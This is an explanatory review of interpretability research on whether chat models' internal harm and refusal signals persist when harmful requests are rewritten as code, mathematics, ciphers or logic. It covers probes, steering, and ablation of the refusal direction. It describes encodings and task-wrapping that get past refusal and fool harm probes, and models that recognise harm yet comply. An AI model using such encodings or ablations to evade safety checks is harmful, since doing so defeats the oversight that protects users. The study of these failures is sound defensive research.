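# Do language models' internal representations of harm survive translation into mathematics, code, ciphers or logic?

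## The question and the tools needed to answer it

Chat models are language models trained to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Developers then give them safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Much of what researchers know about this refusal comes from requests in ordinary prose. But a user can write the same request as a computer program, a mathematics problem, a set of logical formulas or cipher text, and some models that would refuse the prose will answer the rewritten version.

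Chat models contain numerical signals that separate harmful from harmless requests, and other signals that drive refusal. The question is whether these signals still appear when a request is translated into mathematics, code, a cipher or logic. The answer affects what developers should do. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they need to repair the link between representation and action if a model still represents the harm but fails to act on it, and need more or better safety data if it no longer represents the harm.

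### Kinds of encoding

An encoded request is any request, harmful or harmless, that someone has rewritten in one of these forms.

Altered characters and ciphers change how a request is spelled but keep its original words. Altered characters include look-alike letters from another alphabet and the bold alphabet of mathematical typesetting, which is unrelated to restating a request as mathematics. The result can look almost like plain English to a person, but a model receives text as tokens (words or fragments of words), and unusual characters break a word into many more fragments. Zhang and colleagues found that look-alike letters raised the number of tokens per character about fourfold. Decoding ability, meaning whether a model can recover the plain text, varies a great deal. The four models in their study, all fairly small, scored between 0.88 and 0.98 out of 1 on look-alike letters, but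 none could read base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits.

Code, mathematics and logic restate the content in another notation. A formula can't be decoded letter by letter into the original sentence, so the model has to infer what the variables and functions stand for. The translated request may also keep some revealing English words, such as in variable names, and these may partly explain any signal that survives.

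Researchers can also teach a model a cipher by fine-tuning it (training it further) on enciphered text until it reads and writes the cipher fluently. Poor decoding then can't explain any failures, but the extra training may have changed how the model represents harm.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. It contains hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

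A layer does not replace the list it receives. It reads the list, computes something, and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream, and for one token it grows like this:

$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{attention}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is a token's activation at the start of layer $l$. Attention brings in information from that token and earlier ones, and the MLP, a small neural network, then processes each token separately. Whatever one layer adds stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it. Because attention can't use later tokens, the last token of a request is the first whose activation can reflect the whole request, so it is a natural place to look for a representation of harm.

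### Directions and the difference of means

An activation is a point in a space with thousands of axes, just as a pair of numbers is a point on a sheet of paper. A direction is a fixed vector in that space along which some property varies. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store concepts as directions. It holds for many concepts and fails for others: Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list sentiment and truthfulness among the successes, while days of the week lie on a circle. They argue that a claim about a direction has a definite meaning only for a particular model, place in the model, definition of the concept and dataset. A "harm direction" is therefore specific to a model, a layer and someone's choice of harmful prompts.

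The usual way to find one is the difference of means. Run a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones through the model, record the activation $h(t)$ of each request $t$ at a chosen layer and token, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} h(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} h(t)$$

The sets can be small. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used 128 requests of each sort in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The length of $r$ is the distance between the two averages. Dividing $r$ by its length gives a unit vector $\hat r$, which keeps only the direction. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this unit vector in *HARC*. The projection of an activation $h$, $\hat r \cdot h$, measures how far the activation lies along that direction.

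The refusal direction and the harmfulness direction matter most for what follows. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from the tokens just after the request. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found a separate harmfulness direction at the request's last token.

### Probes and AUROC

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. The researcher runs labelled requests through the model, saves the activations and fits the classifier to them, without changing the model. Logistic regression, which learns one weight for each number in the activation, is a common choice. Projecting activations onto a difference of means also works as a probe. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that difference-of-means probes for true and false statements generalised as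 well as other methods, and that their directions had more influence on the model's output.

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1.0, and anything below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score harmless requests higher. Modest scores are easy to get without detecting harm. In the prompt lists that Zhang and colleagues used, the harmful requests were slightly longer (86 characters on average against 74), and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.654.

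*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews what researchers can conclude from a probe's good score. A flexible probe can memorise its training examples, so some researchers also train it on randomised labels and measure how much better it does on the real ones. A more serious problem is that the probe is trained separately from the model, so a good score doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

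A low probe score can also mislead, because the model may represent the information in different terms from the ones the probe uses. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces in its activations reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 percent.

### Steering and ablation

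To find out what a direction causes, researchers change the activations while the model is running. Steering adds the direction, and ablation removes it:

$$\text{steering: } x' = x + r \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

Arditi and colleagues steered at a single layer, on every token. They ablated at every layer and every token, so that no later layer could add the direction back. These tests can support two conclusions that a probe score alone does not. If steering makes a model refuse a harmless request, the direction is enough to produce refusal. If ablation stops the model from refusing harmful requests, refusal depends on the direction.

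### A worked example: the probe fails, the information remains

Suppose that each activation had only two numbers. Plain harmful requests average (4, 1) and plain harmless ones (1, 1). The difference of means is (3, 0), so the unit direction is (1, 0), and projecting an activation onto it gives the first number. When both sets of requests are encoded, the harmful ones average (1, 4) and the harmless ones (1, 2).

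| Requests | Average activation | Score along (1, 0), from plain requests | Score along (0, 1), from encoded requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful | (4, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| Plain, harmless | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Encoded, harmful | (1, 4) | 1 | 4 |
| Encoded, harmless | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |

A transferred probe is one that a researcher trains on plain requests and applies unchanged to encoded ones. In this example it gives both encoded groups an average score of 1 and cannot tell them apart. A refitted probe, which the researcher trains afresh on encoded requests, finds the difference (0, 2) and separates the groups, 4 against 2. So "the probe fails" and "the information is gone" are different findings, and only the first is true here. (Terms vary: *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which follows a model through its training, has "frozen" and "refit" for much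 the same pair.)

Real cases fall between complete transfer and none. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived an approximate error rate for a transferred probe:

$$\text{error} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u \rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

Here $u$ is the difference of means for encoded requests, $\sigma$ is the spread of their scores along the plain direction, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve below a given value. The important term is $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between the plain and encoded differences. In the example the two differences are perpendicular, so $\alpha$ is 0 and the error is 50 percent, no better than chance. If $u$ has length 2, as above, and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the error falls to about 16 percent when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and to about 2 percent when $\alpha$ is 1.

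The formula assumes that the researcher has moved the probe's cut-off to the midpoint of the encoded groups. Without that step, the probe can do worse. The natural cut-off for the plain requests is 2.5, halfway between 1 and 4. A monitor with that cut-off would pass nearly every harmful encoded request as harmless, because both encoded groups average 1. An encoding could also push all requests above the cut-off and cause constant false alarms. AUROC would not detect either shift because it depends only on ranking.

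Marks and Tegmark compared statements about cities with the same statements negated by "not". In one Llama 2 model, the directions from false to true for the two sets were opposite in the early layers, roughly perpendicular further up, and aligned in later layers. A probe trained on one set and tested on the other could therefore rank statements backwards, fail to separate true from false, or succeed, depending on the layer. Failure at a single layer is thus weak evidence that a concept has not carried over.

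Success also needs checking, because a probe can succeed without detecting harm. A refitted probe will use any difference between the encoded groups, including a difference in length, which most encodings preserve. A transferred probe tested on encoded copies of its training requests may succeed only by matching each copy to its original. Zhang and colleagues withdrew one of their own results after discovering this problem.

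### What can happen to a harmful encoded request

Developers want the model to refuse the harmful request and answer a harmless one in the same encoding. There are five other possible results. "Recognising" harm here means a measurable difference in activations, and doesn't imply that the model has a view about harm.

| What happens | Can the model restate the request in plain words? | Harm signal at the end of the request | Harm signal during the answer | Refusals |
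|---|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot read the request | No | No | No | Similar for harmful and harmless |
| It reads the request but does not represent it as harmful | Yes | No, even with a refitted probe | No | Few for either |
| It represents the harm, but refusal is not triggered | Yes | Yes | Usually | Few for either |
| It recognises the harm only while answering | Yes | No | Yes | Few at the outset |
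| It refuses because of the form alone | Usually | Yes or no | Does not arise | Many for both |

Refusal rates on harmful requests cannot separate these cases, so a study also needs harmless requests in the same encoding as controls. Mistral-7B, one of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, refused every request in bold mathematical letters, harmful or harmless. Its refusals made it look perfectly safe, but when asked to restate the requests, it could not decode any of them. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99 percent of both harmful and harmless requests in look-alike letters, yet it could read them, so their form was triggering the refusals. Part of that form was an introductory sentence announcing an encoding. When the researchers put that sentence in front of unaltered harmless requests, the model still refused 83 percent of them.

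A model that passes the restating test can decode a request when asked to, but it may not do so when told to answer it. In that case, the harm signal could be absent because the model never decoded the request.

A probe is most useful when a model represents a request as harmful but doesn't refuse it. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that vary their computation from token to token. It separates "readout", whether activations represent harmful intent, from "action", whether the model turns that representation into a refusal. In its tests, a probe at layer 16 strongly marked a prompt as harmful, but a change at one later layer was still enough to reverse the outcome. Chua and colleagues saw a similar split with plain-language prompts that ask the model to play a persona. The activations stayed high along the harmfulness direction but dropped along the refusal direction.

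A model may recognize harm only after it begins to answer, so researchers also need to measure activations during the response. Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the response to build separate directions for that stage. Harmful requests that an attacker had reworded in innocent-sounding prose scored low for harm at the end of the prompt but high once the model was writing its answer. If the model answers an encoded request in plain English, however, the activations may reflect the harmful English in the answer, so a high score is only weak evidence that the model represented the encoded request as harmful.

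The hardest distinction to make is between harm that the model does not represent and harm that it represents in an unfamiliar place. Zhang and colleagues tried to make this distinction for their encodings but left open whether the information was lost or unused. In the two-number example, a refitted probe would find the harm along (0, 1), but if the layers that produce refusal respond only to the first number, that information would not affect whether the model refuses. A researcher could use steering to test whether the model uses the information, by adding the refitted direction to its activations on harmless encoded requests and checking whether it starts to refuse them, or to describe them as harmful when asked.

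## Steering and ablation experiments on plain-language requests

Researchers first separated chat models' internal representations of harm from those of refusal using requests in ordinary prose. Their results show what to look for in an encoded request, and at which layers and tokens.

### How researchers found the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues computed a difference of means at every layer and at each token of the template that follows a request (the fixed markers that tell a chat model the user has finished), which gave them many candidate directions. They tested each candidate on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They kept the one whose removal most reduced refusals of harmful requests, considering only candidates that caused refusals when added to harmless requests and whose removal barely changed the model's output on harmless requests. They repeated the search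 in 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Because phrase-matching is a poor measure of what an answer contains, they also had a separate model, Llama Guard 2, check each answer for harmful content. Removing the direction stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse most of 100 harmless instructions. Removing it barely changed the models' scores on general knowledge and arithmetic, but it lowered their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods.

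Refusal of plain requests in these models therefore depends on a single direction, but the experiment does not show what that direction represents. Arditi and colleagues computed it from harmful and harmless prompts, chose it for its effect on refusal, and described the name "refusal direction" as functional. It could represent harm, danger, declining to answer, or some mixture. A low reading on a harmful request in code would suggest that the model had not represented the harm if the direction stands for harm. But if it stands only for refusal, the model may still have represented the harm elsewhere.

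### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues noticed that chat models refused harmful requests much less often when the template tokens after the request were missing, so refusal seemed to form over those tokens. They compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last template token in models from the Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so harm and refusal occur together in most data. The informative cases are the mistakes, where a model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Zhao and colleagues located the cluster of activations for refused harmful requests and the cluster for accepted harmless requests, then checked which cluster the mistakes were closer to.

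| The model's mistake | Nearer cluster at the end of the request | Nearer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a harmful request | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Refuses a harmless request | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of how the model responded. A few tokens later, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Neighbouring tokens did not show the grouping by harm.

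These distances also give every request a harmfulness score and a refusal score. Prompts that people had written to get past refusal had negative refusal scores overall, but some kinds still had high harmfulness scores. Retraining a model to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal almost unchanged, so the researchers proposed using it as a detector, called Latent Guard.

### A task that sets the two directions against each other

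Nearness to a cluster is only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues used steering to test for causation. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. But adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates could not show that the directions do different things.

The experiment added a question after each request asking whether the request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A harmful request would therefore call for "Certainly", whereas a refusal would call for "No".

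| Request | Without steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The bottom right cell is the most informative. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it to a harmful request should have reinforced the answer "Certainly". Instead, the model answered "No", which in this task means that the request could not cause harm.

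Readers of the work objected to calling that "No" a refusal, arguing that the model is answering the question, while a true refusal would mean declining to answer. On this view, the result may be evidence against the idea that the refusal direction produces refusal. The researchers replied that they had told the model to choose between two words, and that "refusal rate" in this task meant the rate of "No". They agreed that the direction may work at a shallow level, by making refusal-like words more likely. Without the two-word restriction, they expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No". They left open whether models have any higher-level concept of declining.

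The objection that a direction may merely promote certain words casts more doubt on the label "refusal direction" than on the label "harmfulness direction". Adding the harmfulness direction makes a model refuse in ordinary use but say "Certainly" in the inversion task, and a direction that merely promoted certain words could not easily do both.

Replication is a bigger worry, because the causal evidence for a harmfulness direction is good in some models but doubtful in others. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ran a similar test and flipped 33 percent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23 percent in a first run on Llama-3.1-8B. But in a rerun that matched the lengths of the steering vectors and used random directions as a control, the harm direction flipped none of Llama's replies and pushed them towards "safe". *Decided Upstream, Written Late*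 (2026), a study of a multilingual model, also reports that the effect of adding a harm direction once, at layer 10, died away before the output.

### From recognising harm to writing a refusal

If harm and refusal are separate signals, something in the model must connect them. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, looked for the connection in 18 pairs of models, each made up of a base model, fresh from pretraining, and the chat model that its developers built from it. The models had between 1 and 27 billion parameters. To find where harm becomes readable, the researchers trained probes on what each attention or MLP step adds to the residual stream. To find where refusal comes from, they measured how far an activation $h$ favours refusal words $R$ over compliance words $C$:

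$$\text{refusal evidence}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

Here $z_w(h)$ is the score that word $w$ would get if the model had to choose its next word from $h$ straight away. The amount of refusal a step adds is the evidence after the step minus the evidence before it. The researchers then subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, so that a step that pushes equally towards refusal on every request scores zero.

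Probes detected harm better from attention steps than from MLP steps in all 36 models, with the largest gap in the early layers. MLP steps contributed more to refusal than attention steps did in all 18 chat models, mostly near the end of the network. Probes could already detect harm in the base models, and chat training did not make it systematically easier to detect. The MLP steps' contribution to refusal rose from the base model to the chat model in every pair, and the median share of it from the last quarter of the network rose from 23 to 64 percent. Their contribution to refusal words also grew relative to matched control words, from a ratio of 1.1 to 4.2, so they were not simply contributing more to all words.

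An intervention by Weng and colleagues supports the link between attention steps and MLP steps. Altering attention steps early in the network shifted the refusal evidence at the end. Restoring the later MLP steps to their original values removed much more of that shift than restoring the later attention steps did.

They took the chat-model readings just before the answer begins, where Zhao and colleagues had found activations grouping by refusal, so a probe for harm at that point may partly detect the coming refusal. That can't be the whole explanation, since harm was readable in base models too. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, likewise found harmful requests separable in 12 models, including base models and models with their refusal behaviour removed, with an average AUROC of 0.982.

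*Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports similar results for one model. Harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart at layer 9, but the separation was modest even there. The change that accompanies refusal was small at layer 4 and nearly forty times as large by layer 18. This change was almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer.

A model can therefore recognize a request as harmful and still comply. *SafeDepth* counts how often this happened in a version of Llama 3 that skips some layers. A probe at layer 16 detected harmful intent with an AUROC of 0.946. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 scored as harmful at layer 20 and still got a harmful answer. Changing a single later layer only occasionally changed the outcome. Skipping a layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six combinations of prompt and layer, and running a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal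 in one, while 170 refusals stayed refusals.

In another example, the researchers copied one activation from a request for a tutorial on exploiting a software flaw into a request for a tutorial on repairing it. The model opened with something like a refusal, then described the repair. The copied activation had transferred a tendency to refuse but not the harmful task. This was a single case, but a random replacement of the same size did not have this effect.

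### What refusal responds to

Even when a model represents a request in detail, its refusal may depend on very little of that detail. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, using 42 pairs of closely matched requests that call for opposite moral judgements. The experiment copied the part of the activation that represents moral content from one request into its partner, and measured how far the model's readouts for refusal and for moral judgement moved. It started by copying 1 direction and increased the number to 16.

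| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Effects are given as fractions of the effect of copying everything. Copying more moral content kept shifting judgement, while the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Copying a single harm direction moved refusal by 0.33, as much as any of the wider sets. Refusal in OLMo-3 seems to respond to a narrow harm signal, and about three-quarters of what drives it lies outside the moral directions.

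This is suggestive evidence from one model. With 42 pairs, the 95 percent interval for the main difference between judgement and refusal includes zero, and OLMo-3 refuses little to begin with (about 17 percent of the most severe requests in one test of harmful intent). Llama-3.1-8B behaved differently: copying moral content moved refusal by 0.85 and judgement by 0.79, so its refusal draws on much more than a harm signal. Removing its refusal direction also cut its accuracy at moral judgement from 0.75 to 0.60, whereas doing the same to OLMo-3 barely changed its accuracy. The results for a Qwen2.5 model fell in between and were inconclusive, and those for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B pointed towards a harm signal but were only correlational.

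If refusal depends on a narrow trigger, it could fail on encoded requests. A model could identify what a piece of code is for, and even label it harmful when asked, without producing the particular signal that triggers refusal.

### The effect of layer and token position

Results can depend on where a researcher measures. Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, studied models that pass their activations through the same block of layers several times. Whoever runs such a model can choose the number of loops, and fewer loops take less computation. The main models in the study, from the Ouro family, normally use four loops.

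After one loop, a refitted probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well as at full depth. The refusal direction from full depth separated them less well on the same activations, because the direction was still changing at that point. The last column below uses the harm gap, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones.

| Model | AUROC after one loop, refitted probe | AUROC after one loop, full-depth direction | Cosine between one-loop and full-depth refusal directions | Share of full-depth harm gap kept after one loop |
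|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.960 | 0.880 | 0.412 | 0.359 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.967 | 0.887 | 0.486 | 0.161 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.982 | 0.966 | 0.842 | 0.555 |

This is a real counterpart to the two-number example, comparing different depths with the same weights and requests. But the method also differed. The refitted probe was trained on harm labels, while the full-depth direction came from the difference between prompts the model refused and prompts it answered, so some of the gap may come from the method. Azizi and colleagues suggest that models whose refusal direction settles earlier keep more of their refusal behaviour. The largest model fits that pattern, but the order of the two smaller ones is the reverse of what the pattern predicts.

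Steering again gave mixed results. Removing the refusal direction at full depth cut refusals of harmful prompts from 95 to 13 percent in Ouro-1.4B, but only from 95 to 89 percent in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Adding the direction back after one loop made Ouro-1.4B-Thinking better at distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts. It refused 91 percent of harmful prompts, up from 32 percent, and 69 percent of harmless ones, up from 49 percent. In the other two models, adding the direction raised both refusal rates by similar amounts, so they distinguished the prompts little better than before.

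Ordinary models don't lose refusal first when they do less computation, either. With two of its 28 layers removed, the non-looped model Qwen3-1.7B kept 89 percent of its harm gap but only about 63 percent of its score on a maths test. In looped models, a harm signal can remain after the refusal that normally follows it is lost, but this may happen more easily in them than in other models.

The effect of changing a model's activations also depends on the token position. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, took 40 pairs of prompts that differ only in a key word, such as a question about making a bomb and the same question about making a cake. They copied activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one, a few layers at a time, and recorded which copies made the model refuse. Copying at the harmful word made the model refuse, as expected, since this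 carries over the word's meaning. Copying at the tokens just after it had almost no effect in the early layers but a very strong effect in the middle layers. The effect faded over the following tokens and recovered only partly at the last one.

A probe at the last token would therefore miss the refusal signal where it is strongest. This makes a negative result from the last token alone less convincing, especially for a long program or proof in which the harmful content comes early. The finding doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, who were looking for the place where harm and refusal can be told apart. In short questions like these, the token just after the harmful word may also be the last token of the request.

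### Whether harm is one direction or several

A difference of means always gives one direction, however many the model uses. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 separate probes on Llama-3.1-8B, each for one kind of harm, such as employment scams or racial hate. They then asked how many directions it takes to account for all 55. Their measure, the effective rank, is the smallest number $K$ of shared axes for which

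$$s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_K^2 \;\ge\; \tau\,\left(s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_{55}^2\right)$$

Here $s_i$ measures how much of the probes' directions lies along their $i$-th most important shared axis, and $\tau$ is the proportion to be accounted for. With $\tau$ set to 95 percent, $K$ was 1 in every layer except the second to last. By this measure, the many kinds of harm almost share a single direction.

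Other results from the same study make that conclusion hard to accept without qualification. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe was still highly accurate, so the model holds the same information in more than one direction. The probes were also trained on only ten harmful prompts for each kind of harm, with ten general instructions as the harmless baseline. Using the same sort of harmless text in every comparison would itself make the 55 directions more similar. On new datasets, the average accuracy of residual-stream probes dropped from 0.89 to 0.60, and the words that most strongly activated the weapons probe at one layer included "Halifax" and "Fairfield". Some of the shared direction probably reflects a difference between datasets.

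Zhao and colleagues found more variety in harmfulness directions, which differed from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions were more alike. The OLMo-3 experiment gives another reason not to rely on rank. Copying only the most prominent moral direction changed both refusal and judgement by 5 percent or less, so the direction that varies most need not be the one that affects behaviour.

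A reasonable reading is that models represent harm with a shared component, parts specific to each kind of harm, and a good deal of duplication. Refusal comes closer to a single direction, at least in the models that Arditi and colleagues tested. A probe transferred to encoded requests might therefore keep working for one kind of harm and fail for another, and an average over categories would hide the difference. If removing one harm direction did not change behaviour, that would not show that the model ignores harm.

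### What this implies for encoded requests

A model could represent the harm in an encoded request and still answer it. Refusal requires a further step, which models learn mostly after pretraining, and an unfamiliar notation might not trigger it. Activation along the harmfulness direction would then be high at the end of the request, while activation along the refusal direction would be low at the end of the prompt. Chua and colleagues try to prevent this failure by training the two directions to move together.

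Recognition can also fail. When Weng and colleagues compared several kinds of prompt meant to get past refusal, those that wrapped a harmful request in another task had the lowest recognition scores in all three models and succeeded most often. Other kinds reduced recognition less but still weakened refusal. Requests in code or formal logic may be more like the wrapped requests than the other kinds. Hu and colleagues warn that their detector may miss enciphered text, because a model that can't decode a request may never produce the signal it detects.

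Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so what a measurement finds can depend on when it is taken. In six such models, Weng and colleagues could detect a representation of harm throughout the reasoning, but the refusal signal stayed weak until just before the answer, then jumped. A model might therefore decode a cipher in its reasoning and represent the harm from then on, but show little sign of refusal until it is about to answer. A weak refusal signal halfway through the reasoning would not mean that the model was going to comply, and a measurement at the end of the encoded request might come too early to detect the harm.

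## Controlled tests of whether harmfulness probes read meaning or wording

Harmful requests in plain English tend to contain telltale words and follow a few familiar phrasings. Translating them into code, mathematics or logic removes most of these cues. A probe that depends on wording would therefore fail on a formula even if the model represented the harm in it. To interpret a probe's score on encoded requests, researchers first need to know whether it detects meaning or wording in plain ones.

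### Evidence that probes depend on wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on the last layer's activation at the last token in seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets.

They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The probes had been trained on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful prompts from one of two other datasets. The probes correctly classified 79 to 95 percent of new harmless prompts, but only 0 to 43 percent of harmful prompts from two new datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench.

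A much simpler classifier, which counts words and short word sequences without access to the model, did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. It scored between 84 and 100 percent, mostly above 95.

In the most direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites, keeping their harmless meaning, most of the false alarms disappeared. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent.

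| Model | Source of prompts | Original prompts | Harmless rewrites | Paraphrased harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

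The probes also wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which deliberately contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. Changing the layer or the type of classifier made little difference, and probes on base models failed on new datasets much as those on chat models did. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned phrasing and trigger words instead of harm.

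### Weak points in the inference

These results show that the probes were unreliable, but not that the models fail to represent harm. Wang and colleagues also attribute the failures to the probes. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5 percent of the time. That test is not decisive, because it used datasets in their original wording, where counting alarming words might also separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It also left out the harmless rewrites that the probes had misclassified.

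A probe learns whatever most easily separates its training examples. If phrasing alone separates them, training does not require the probe to detect harm, however clearly the model represents it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that concept probes in general often reach high accuracy while relying on features that only correlate with the concept.

The training data contained several shortcuts that the probes could have learned. Llorente-Saguer found that every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so final punctuation alone separated the two with an AUROC above 0.99. A rewrite that kept the structure of an AdvBench prompt would probably have kept the full stop. But punctuation can't be the whole explanation, because HarmBench prompts have no final punctuation and the probes misclassified their rewrites almost as often. Sentence form may matter too. The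 probes did worst when their harmful training examples came from ForbiddenQuestions and the harmful test prompts were instructions. A probe that had learned to associate questions with harm and instructions with safety would fail this way.

The collapse in accuracy on new datasets may also exaggerate what the probes had lost, because accuracy, unlike AUROC, suffers when all the scores shift relative to the probe's cut-off. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), a cut-off that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The same probes' ability to rank OR-Bench's toxic prompts above its harmless ones had worsened but not collapsed, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84.

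Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested probes on 18 datasets of ordinary requests, harmful requests and attacks on AI systems. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when training included prompts from every dataset, and 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6 percent of the time from features derived from the activations. Most of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so identifying the dataset was often enough to get the label right.

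The paraphrasing test lacks a control, because Wang and colleagues paraphrased only the harmless rewrites. A probe that treats any unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would also have done better on the paraphrases, and the results on new datasets suggest that these probes tended to do so. Paraphrasing the harmful originals as well would have shown whether the probes could detect harm when it was worded differently.

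Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations along the directions in which they vary most, and found that harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites overlapped. They took this as a sign that structure shapes activations more than meaning does. That may be true, but the plot leaves out directions along which prompts vary less. In the models Llorente-Saguer studied, the harm direction was at about 82 degrees to the direction in which harmless prompts vary most, so it could easily be missing from such a plot.

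### Training on a harder contrast

One way to keep a probe from relying on alarming words is to train it on harmful and harmless prompts that share those words. Tsatsos did this with XSTest, which contrasts the question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. Tsatsos trained each probe on seven groups of prompts and tested it on an eighth. In the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, which Wang and colleagues had also studied, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.948 and 0.951. The best text-only classifier scored 0.728.

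These models therefore contain a signal that separates harm from alarming words, and Wang and colleagues' probes probably missed it because their training data could be classified without it. Tsatsos also averaged activations over the last eight tokens and chose the layer that worked best on the training groups, and these differences in method may have helped.

The probes' advantage over the text-only classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, where probes trained on base models beat it by 0.03 to 0.20. They flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions. The labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process, so some of these false alarms may be debatable. Still, the large gap between the two kinds of harmless prompt suggests that the probes partly detect how harmful a request sounds.

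Llorente-Saguer got better results from the easy contrast, fitting a direction on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts with final punctuation removed. The direction ranked harmful prompts from two unseen datasets above Alpaca prompts with an average AUROC of about 0.96, and above XSTest's harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.98. The models were small (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters). The comparison with XSTest was also easier than Tsatsos's, because the harmful prompts came from other datasets and so differed from the harmless ones in style as well as in harm.

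### Varying harm and alarming words separately

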